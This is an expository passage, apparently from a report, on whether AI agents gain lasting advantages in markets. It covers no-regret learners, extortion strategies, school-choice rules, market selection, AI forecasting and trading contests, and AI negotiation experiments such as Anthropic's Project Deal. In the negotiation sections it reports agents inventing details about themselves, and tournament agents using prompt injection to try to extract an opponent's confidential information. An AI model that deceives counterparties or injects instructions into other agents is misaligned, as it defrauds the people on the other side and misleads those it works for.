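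The same ceiling applies to every no-regret learner that has only two actions, and to every no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the minimax value, so a patient optimizer gains no lasting advantage. Exceeding the ceiling requires a general-sum game, a learner with at least three actions and a learning rule that relies on long-run averages. The buyer in the auction has only two bids, but its value changes, and the seller can exploit it because it learns about each value separately. Braverman and colleagues constructed a buyer that also compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as if its value were lower. Against that buyer, the seller can earn at most a vanishing amount more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

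Finding a near-optimal plan for exploiting a learner is also computationally hard in general. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) considered an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. They showed that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff in every general-sum game. This is a worst-case result, however. The auction's schedule is easy to compute, and an optimizer can profit a great deal from a plan that is far from the best.

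An optimizer that does not know the learner's payoffs has to discover them through play. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the optimizer can find its best commitment in a manageable number of rounds against any learner with no swap regret. Against mean-based learners, which are the easiest to exploit, the number of rounds needed in that game grows exponentially with the number of actions. A company with many customers who all use the same published algorithm could skip most of this effort by studying the code.

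Most real markets have more than two participants, and the results for them are mixed. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners gets less than its Stackelberg value. But *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes an online marketplace whose owner sets the rules and has more data than any of the sellers. Even if every seller uses an algorithm with no swap regret, which protects a learner on its own from manipulation, the owner may still profit from manipulating the sellers as a group.

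Collina and colleagues found algorithms that prevent this without any shared secret randomness. But every seller has to follow the scheme and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can prevent it in all games, unless a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of computing equilibria is false. So an AI agent that runs a marketplace might have a lawful advantage over its sellers' agents that the sellers could not efficiently remove by using better algorithms.

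### An extortion strategy

Commitment can also work against a rival that the optimizer knows nothing about. The prisoner's dilemma is the same kind of game as the one between the two lamp shops. Each player either cooperates or defects. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting is better in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other.

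Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair share in the repeated game, which theorists had generally assumed was impossible. They call this "extortion", but the extortioner only chooses between the two permitted moves. One of these strategies depends only on the last round and cooperates with the probabilities in the second column below.

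| Last round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating now | Change since last round | Extortioner's score above 1, minus three times the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column shows the change in the extortioner's rate of cooperation, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the rate cannot keep rising or falling for ever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the number in the same row of the third, so the last column must also average zero. The extortioner's average gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 is therefore exactly three times the partner's gain, whatever the partner does.

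If the partner always defects, both players average 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so the partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91) and the extortioner averages 41/11 (about 3.73), which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A partner that adjusts its play to raise its own score therefore tends towards full cooperation, and each gain it makes raises the extortioner's score by three times as much. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory does not help the partner escape the extortion.

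### Refusing to be extorted

A partner that understands it is being extorted can refuse to cooperate. This lowers both players' payoffs, but the extortioner's falls more, so the extortioner might respond by asking for less. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Press and Dyson point out that refusal is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and will not change it.

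People often refuse to cooperate with extortionate strategies. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against one of four computer programs, without telling them that their opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate, and two used "generous" strategies, which also tie the players' scores together but never let the program score more than its partner in the long run. The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as the theory predicts, but they earned only 19.2 and 20.8 euro cents a round, whereas the generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7. The students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 percent against the generous ones, although full cooperation would have earned them the most in both cases.

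That result may not carry over to AI agents. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a similar experiment in which extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortioners eventually averaged more than the score for mutual cooperation. People may refuse extortion partly to punish another person, and may see little point in punishing a machine. If so, a rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves could weaken people's resistance to them.

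How much a player gains also depends on its power over others. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes groups in which one player could replace a partner. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 behaved extortionately and averaged 27.1 cents a round, against 22.1 for the rest. Their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only made cooperation break down.

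A partner can also commit to resisting. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner scores lower the more unfair its demands are, so it maximizes its own score by offering an equal split. One such strategy simply repeats its last move if that move scored well and switches otherwise. The weaker player therefore doesn't need to match the extortioner's sophistication, but it must hold out longer than the extortioner.

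### When everyone copies the winner

An agent that wins every match can still die out in a population. When two extortioners meet, they end up defecting forever, because neither cooperates after a round in which both defected. Each then scores 1 per round, whereas two cooperators score 3 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) simulated populations in which strategies multiply in proportion to their scores. It tested a close relative of extortion that fixes the opponent's score at 2. This strategy won every direct contest with the repeat-or-switch strategy, averaging about 2.45 to its opponent's 2, but it died out because it also held its own copies to 2.

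Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in all but very small populations. This exception matters because many markets have only two or three large firms. A firm with large cash reserves can also survive for years while its strategy earns less than a rival's, so the evolutionary results don't reliably predict how soon an extortionate firm would fail.

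They also assume that strategies cannot tell who they are playing. Adami and Hintze gave their strategy a tag, so that it could cooperate with its own copies and coerce everyone else. It could then take over a population of constant defectors, provided that it started with more than a fifth of the total. Adami and Hintze expect such an advantage to be short-lived, as rivals evolve to counteract the recognition. AI agents might keep it for longer, because copies of one program could prove their identity cryptographically, and a rival cannot easily forge such a proof. (Where cooperation means keeping prices high, as it does for the lamp shops, it comes at the customers' expense, a problem that also arises with learning algorithms that set prices.)

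### When the simpler player gains

In all these cases the advantage goes to whoever can make the other side adapt, and that need not be the better strategist. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) analyses a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning ability and one that has to use a finite automaton. It considers only "connected" automata, in which no move by the opponent can rule out any state for good. The rational player can therefore experiment without lasting harm, learn which machine it faces, and play the best reply from then on. This approach is at least as good as any other, whatever machine the other side picks.

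The simpler player knows that its opponent will find and play the best reply to any machine, so it can choose a machine whose best reply suits it. In the Cournot game, suppose that one firm's program makes 6 units every day and can do nothing else, while the other firm has a sophisticated agent. The agent soon works out that its best response is to make 3 units. The program then earns 18 and the agent earns 9. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail" in their paper, which is subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak".

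Gilboa and Samet also show that rigidity doesn't help in a zero-sum game, because the rational player can drive the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the highest payoff it can guarantee itself against any opponent. In general-sum games, a sophisticated agent can respond by becoming rigid too. If it could bind itself to 6 units first, the crude firm would lose by sticking to its plan. But if both have already bound themselves, the price is zero and neither earns anything. A firm may also find it hard to convince a rival that its agent cannot change, since anyone who can install a program can usually replace it.

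This weakens the claim that a superior strategist would dominate a market. If an agent is known for always finding the best response, rivals can exploit that by committing to a strategy first. The agent can avoid this only by committing earlier, by concealing how well it adapts, or by sometimes accepting a loss to protect a reputation for not giving way. A good strategist may well manage one of these, but its advantage then depends on timing and on what rivals believe about it, as well as on how well it calculates.

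### School places and honest families

The rules can determine whether strategic skill brings any advantage. Until 2005, Boston assigned children to public schools by a method now called the Boston mechanism. Families ranked the schools. Each school began by admitting children who had ranked it first, in order of priority, and those places were final. If it had places left, it then considered children who had ranked it second, and so on.

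Suppose three schools, A, B and C, have one place each, and Ana, Ben and Cam all prefer A to B and B to C. Cam has the highest priority at A, and Ana has priority over Ben at B. If all three families are honest, Cam gets A, Ana gets B and Ben gets C. But if Ben's parents put B first, he gets it in the first round. Ana then loses A to Cam, finds B full and has to go to C. Ben has gained at Ana's expense without his parents breaking any rule.

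Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analysed this mechanism when some families report their true preferences and others choose their best reply. In equilibrium, the mechanism assigns places as if the honest families' children had lost their priority to the strategic families' children. Pathak and Sönmez list several other school districts that used the mechanism, including Denver and Minneapolis. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) suggest that officials like it because it gives the largest number of children their reported first choice. That number can overstate how many children get their real first choice if families have stopped reporting it.

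Under an alternative called deferred acceptance, a school's offers are provisional until the process ends. If Ben ranks B first, he gets a provisional place there, but he loses it when A rejects Ana and she applies to B, where she has higher priority. He ends up at C however he ranks the schools. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for families, meaning that no family can gain by misreporting its preferences. In a later paper on school admissions, Pathak and Sönmez report that Boston's school committee voted in June 2005 to adopt it. The old mechanism's harm to less sophisticated families was a key factor in the decision.

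Pathak and Sönmez showed that strategic families do at least as well under the Boston mechanism, in the equilibrium that is best for them, as under deferred acceptance, so they have a reason to defend it. But *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) found that in large districts where many children share the same priority, many honest students may prefer the Boston mechanism and many strategic ones may prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups may even benefit from being honest if others know that they are, which resembles the advantage of Gilboa and Samet's simpler player.

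A strategy-proof rule would take away this particular advantage from an AI agent that filled in school forms for its owner. For any given list of preferences, a parent who reported it honestly would do just as well as the agent. The rule only prevents gains from misreporting preferences on the form, so an agent could still be better at finding out which schools are good, or at advising its owner to move house to gain priority. Designers also cannot make every institution strategy-proof, because the property requires a fixed procedure that turns reports into results, and a market in which firms keep inventing new products has no such procedure. When a procedure of this kind is small, software can check a formal model of it for profitable manipulations.

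## Does wealth in a market pass to whoever predicts best or acts fastest?

A trader can grow rich at others' expense by making better forecasts, without outwitting anyone. Economists call the tendency of wealth to move towards traders with more accurate beliefs market selection. Its speed depends on how wrong the other traders are. Milton Friedman and other economists argued in the 1950s that markets work like natural selection, because firms that behave as profit-maximizers gain resources and the rest lose them.

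### Betting on a biased coin

Iris and Joe each have $100 and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Iris believes that the chance of heads is 60 percent, and Joe believes it is 50 percent. One contract pays $1 after heads and another pays $1 after tails. In every round, each trader spends all its wealth on the two contracts, in proportion to its beliefs. Iris therefore puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, while Joe puts $50 on each. (This is the best plan for a trader who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of its wealth.)

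The two of them spend $110 on heads and $90 on tails, and the winning contracts pay out the whole $200. A heads contract therefore costs 55 cents and a tails contract 45 cents. After heads, Iris has $109.09 and Joe has $90.91. After tails, Iris has $88.89 and Joe has $111.11. The ratio of Iris's wealth to Joe's goes from 1 to 1.2 in the first case and to 0.8 in the second. These numbers are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, the ratios of the probabilities that Iris and Joe gave to what happened, and the same multiplication takes place in every later round. The average change in the logarithm of the wealth ratio is

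0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020 per round.

After 100 rounds with 60 heads, Iris has about 7.5 times as much as Joe, or 88 percent of the total. After 500 rounds with 300 heads, she has more than 99.9 percent. The table gives her share against Joe and against each of two other possible rivals, assuming that exactly 60 percent of tosses land heads. One always puts the chance of heads at 58 percent. The other starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely and updates its forecast after each toss.

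| Rounds | Rival always believes 50% | Rival always believes 58% | Rival learns from the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 52% | 89% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 60% | 95% |
| 2,500 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 98% |

An error of two percentage points is a fifth the size of Joe's, but it takes about 25 times as long to cause the same loss. An agent with a small edge in forecasting may therefore need thousands of bets to gain a dominant position. The last column shows that learning greatly slows the transfer of wealth but does not undo early losses.

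Luck also matters for many rounds. Iris is behind Joe after 100 rounds if the coin lands heads 55 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 18 percent. After 500 rounds, her probability of being behind is about 1 percent.

A trader can have a high average return and still go broke. One who bet all $100 on heads at 55 cents would gain 9 percent on average, compared with 1 percent for Iris, but would lose everything the first time the coin landed tails.

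*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) works through a general version of this example. The price of a heads contract is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it rises from 55 cents towards 60 and becomes more accurate as Iris grows richer. The price follows the same path as the forecast of a statistician who started undecided between the two beliefs and updated by Bayes' rule. If every trader is wrong, the least wrong ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at that trader's mistaken belief.

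### What the theorems require

The example depends on a particular way of betting. Blume and Easley had earlier shown that, among traders who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody bets this way, the most accurate forecasters may not prosper. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that when equally patient traders choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out those who don't, even if none of them bets this way.

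Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Only patience and beliefs determine who survives there, so a trader's attitude to risk has no effect. Among equally patient traders, those who update by Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth beforehand have the advantage. Of these, the traders with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better.

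These results depend on complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event that matters to them, and on limits to the total wealth of the economy. They also assume that traders take prices as given, but algorithms that had learned to collude would not do so.

In these models, even a trader with a steady wage can lose everything, and so fail to "survive", by selling claims on all their future income. Bad forecasters gradually do this. Most real workers cannot sell or borrow against decades of wages, which limits how much they can lose. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market structures when traders' beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which restrictions such as borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable.

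### When worse forecasters survive

A patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. Suppose Iris spends 4 percent of her wealth after each round and Joe spends 1 percent. Iris's better forecasts add 0.020 per round to the logarithm of the wealth ratio, but her heavier spending subtracts 0.031. After 100 typical rounds she has about 26 percent of the total, and after 500 she has less than 1 percent. Blume and Easley's survey combines the two effects in a "survival index", the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (the weight it gives to next period's consumption relative to this period's) minus a measure of the error in its beliefs. A trader vanishes if anyone else has a higher index.

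An AI agent could be patient on its owner's behalf. If it reinvests all its profits, it can overtake a more accurate agent whose owner withdraws money every month. Running costs reduce an agent's wealth just as withdrawals do. The survey describes a model by Sciubba in which informed traders have to pay for their information, and uninformed traders survive. If a better forecast requires expensive computing, it has to earn its owner enough extra money to cover that cost.

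Incomplete markets can reverse the result even when two traders are equally patient. In one example from the survey, both can buy only one asset, which doubles in value each period. One trader knows this, while the other believes that it triples. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate trader cannot profit from the mistake because there is nothing else to bet on. The accurate trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent in period 1 to 16 percent in period 5 and 2.5 percent in period 10. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example. They argue that if another contract let the accurate trader bet against the optimist, the optimist's share would shrink toward zero instead.

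The theorem also doesn't apply when total wealth grows too fast. In a fast-growing economy, survival depends partly on how strongly each trader prefers steady to growing consumption, and a trader with less accurate beliefs can end up with nearly all the wealth. This exception would matter if AI caused rapid growth.

Traders can also protect themselves by not betting. The survey describes work by Condie on traders who consider a range of possible probabilities and judge each portfolio by its worst case. If the economy's total income is certain and their own income is safe, such traders can decline to trade and keep what they have. They cannot do this when total income is uncertain, because somebody has to bear that risk and earns a return for doing so. The cautious traders then either avoid the risk and fall behind those who earn the return, or take on risk and behave like people with wrong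 beliefs. People who distrust their own forecasts could therefore stop betting against an AI agent, but a person who held only cash might still lose wealth relative to an agent that owned shares.

### Do AI agents have an edge?

AI forecasters have caught up with skilled people quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by that summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

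People did a little better in the individual rankings. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The differences among bots were much larger than the difference between the two teams. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. If everyone in a market used AI forecasts, the owners of weaker programs might therefore be the most likely to lose money.

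In September 2026, an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A few weeks earlier, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one of the competing bots. These bots are usually specialised systems, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

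An AI can match the best human forecasters without being able to take their money. Iris gains from Joe because the price partly reflects his mistake, and a trader whose forecast always equals the price has no such edge. ForecastBench, a test that includes questions from prediction markets, provides more direct evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting.

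*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been given. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for running so many tests at once. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the human superforecasters. These results don't support the idea that AI forecasters in general could have made money from those prices, although the correction makes a small real edge hard to detect, and a trader can choose which questions to bet on.

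The public trading results are poor, though they come from older models. In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days without human help. Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3 percent and DeepSeek also made a profit, but the other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 62 percent (Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*). All six started with the same money and received the same prompts (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*), but luck could easily explain the differences in their returns. Seventeen days is a short test, and ranking the models by return rewards whichever one took a large risk that happened to pay off.

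*Prediction Arena* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people trade contracts on future events. AI models traded there with real money from 9 February to 9 March 2026. They lost an average of 22.6 percent on Kalshi but only 1.1 percent on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange and choose their own markets. Being free to avoid bad bets may have helped, although the two exchanges differ in other ways. Newer models traded only with simulated money, for three days.

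The published results therefore don't show that AI agents have a trading edge. They don't rule out that a few private agents do, since a firm whose agent reliably beat the market would have little reason to enter it in a public contest.

### Winning by a few millionths of a second

The best evidence of a lasting lawful advantage in trading concerns speed. If a dealer offers to sell a share for £10.00 and news then makes it worth £10.02, the dealer tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. Most exchanges handle messages in the order they arrive, so whoever is first wins. Everyone sees the same news and knows how to respond, and the winner breaks no rule.

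Ordinary trading records show only who won a race to act on a price. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It counts a race when several firms tried to act on the same price at almost the same moment and at least one failed.

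Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change. Aquilina and his co-authors nevertheless estimated that removing these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 percent, and that races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from London, so it is less certain than the count of races.

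Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins, a high concentration, but also for more than 80 percent of losses, because they kept racing one another. No single firm dominated the market as much as Iris did.

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed fast trading firms in Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They found large, persistent differences in performance, with a few firms earning a disproportionate part of the revenue. A firm's speed relative to its rivals explained much of the difference.

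When the exchange began to offer faster connections to firms that kept their computers next to its own, some firms upgraded and moved up the speed ranking, and their trading performance improved. This was close to a test in which contestants trade places. The advantage therefore came at least partly from the connection, which a rival could also buy, so it is poor evidence that a better strategist would dominate.

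Today's most capable AI agents are too slow to take part in these races directly. An agent that needs one second to read a news report and decide what to do takes 100,000 times as long as a race that lasts 10 millionths of a second. It could instead write the simple program that races, or look for mistakes in prices that last for minutes or days, where a better forecast matters more.

### Batch auctions

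Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that faster technology does not compete away the profits from acting first. They studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. Firms had to keep spending on speed to remain competitive.

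Their remedy is for an exchange to collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price in an auction. Orders that arrive within the same interval count as simultaneous. Suppose one firm is 50 millionths of a second faster than its rivals. Its lead matters only if news arrives in the last 50 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one two-thousandth of the interval. If the news arrives earlier, the dealer can cancel the £10.00 offer before the auction. If the dealer doesn't cancel, the firms that want the share must outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.02. The dealer then receives most of the gain that the fastest firm would have taken.

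One objection to batch auctions is that investors must wait for each auction and cannot be sure of the price when they send an order. A wait of a tenth of a second is unlikely to trouble a person, but it can matter to a dealer who needs to offset a purchase on another exchange straight away. An exchange that switched alone could therefore lose business to those that kept trading continuously. Exchanges may also not want to switch. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) points out that exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data, which would be worth less under batch auctions. In 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading.

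Batch auctions also wouldn't stop Iris from winning, because her advantage is better forecasts and she could send her orders at any time before the deadline. If AI agents come to forecast better than market prices, an exchange that adopted batch auctions would remove an advantage of today's fastest firms but not the agents' advantage in forecasting.

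## Does a stronger AI negotiator get better terms for its owner?

Traders on an exchange all see the same prices, but when a buyer and a seller haggle, the price depends partly on who bargains better. A good negotiator can therefore gain on each deal without forecasting anything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in its office with real goods and money.

### A marketplace in an office

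Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in San Francisco let AI agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had a $100 budget. The agents posted offers on Slack, then haggled and closed deals without consulting their owners.

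The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one run was real, and it was one of the all-Opus runs. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them. Nobody learned which run was real, or how the runs differed, until after a survey.

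Models were assigned at random and everyone had the same budget, so the mixed runs come close to making the contestants trade places. The p-value in the table is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated difference | p-value |
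|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller | Price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as buyer | Price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as seller | Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku | Owner's satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |
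| Aggressive instructions, as seller | Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive instructions, as buyer | Price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The average price was $20.05, so the better model was worth 12 or 13 percent of the price to either a buyer or a seller. On the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One of these was a broken folding bike, which the same buyer bought for $65 from Opus and $38 from Haiku.

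Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both sides used Opus. This $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the buyer's disadvantage, because the two averages cover different goods. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid an estimated $2.45 more than an Opus buyer. Even that estimate may be too high, because it is based only on completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

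Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because people chose their own instructions. The estimated effect of aggression on the chance of a sale is also almost as large as the effect of using Opus, but much less certain.

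A sequel in September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested instructions more directly. Agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices, and the researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again made more difference than the instructions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), agents told to be ruthless had a slight advantage, while some cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get one.

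### Why the losing side did not notice

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has little reason to complain if they don't know that another agent could have got $65.

The participants had a better chance of noticing than ordinary customers would, because the survey showed them their results from all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they had bought and sold in the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run. Different goods changed hands in each run, so a person might reasonably prefer a run where they got a worse price but traded for something they really wanted.

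Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realize they are worse off. The ranking result is consistent with that but cannot show that nobody noticed. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate preference for the better agent could easily have gone undetected.

The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and one told Claude it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers with more at stake might push their agents harder or check the results more carefully. Some agents invented details about themselves, such as having just moved house. A false statement about the goods could be misrepresentation in an ordinary sale, so a higher price is evidence of a lawful advantage only if the seller's claims were true.

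### Blunders, patience and a friendly manner

Older models showed a similar pattern in simulations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI models haggle over cars, electronic devices and real estate, using real retail prices. The baseline was deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average price by 1 to 2 percent, and replacing the seller lowered it by 7 to 14 percent. A weak seller's profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because its costs stayed the same. Expensive goods such as houses dominate these averages, so they are a poor guide to small purchases.

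Much of the damage came from blunders. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, then accepted a price close to it, even when that was above the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its budget in about 12 percent of cases. Such mistakes take little skill to exploit, and they become rare as models improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the weakest of three tiers of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the top one.

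Models that avoid blunders still differ in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measures how well 18 models bargain with suppliers while running a simulated online shop. Accepting a supplier's first quote would have kept 50 percent of the bargaining range, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 percent and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 percent. People who bargain without an agent may also be at a disadvantage, since *PieArena* (2026) finds that leading models negotiate as well as MBA students.

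The more capable model does not always get the larger share. As in Go, a model's general strength does not determine how well it will do against a particular opponent. Liang and Xu studied 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer who knew more about demand than the seller bargained over a quantity and a payment. Among OpenAI's models, a GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller got 37.9 percent of the gains from the deal, and replacing the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced this to 35.2 percent. But when leading models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's Qwen got 27 percent as a seller, while Google's Gemini got 48 percent. Project Deal used only Claude models, so it could not detect differences between companies' models.

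An agent's instructions can also matter a great deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, both sides knew how quickly each agent was supposed to lose value from delay. These patience settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. An owner can give an agent a patience setting that differs from the owner's real patience, and so gain some of the advantage of a commitment. In Project Deal, nobody told the other side about the aggressive instructions, which may be one reason those instructions achieved so little.

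When every agent runs on the same model, only the instructions can make a difference. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents. Over about 120,000 negotiations, friendly agents closed more deals but took less from each one, while dominant agents took more per deal. Liang and Xu describe an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who also kept the model fixed and found that delegation amplified differences between the people writing the instructions. These findings are compatible with the office experiments, because the effect of instructions depends on how much the models differ.

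Some tournament agents used prompt injection, which means planting text that the rival's model mistakes for an instruction. 凤凰网 reports that in one negotiation, an agent tried to use it to get confidential information from its opponent. A contest may allow this, but in business it could amount to fraud or hacking, so money gained this way is not evidence that an agent negotiates better within the law.

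A negotiator can take a larger share of the gains from trade without reaching fewer agreements, according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). This matters for market share, because a negotiator that took more from each deal but drove customers away would gain little. In the study, five models received the same expert advice and negotiated 15,000 times. The model that did best as a seller opened far above its cost and then made measured concessions, which gave it both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. A cautious model that conceded quickly as a buyer had the smallest share and the lowest rate of agreement.

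The bargaining partners in these tests were fixed in advance. In an open market, an agent must also find customers, and Opus's two extra deals per person may be partly due to better searching. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market where researchers can study searching, inquiries, bargaining and payment together.

### From a few dollars to a dominant position

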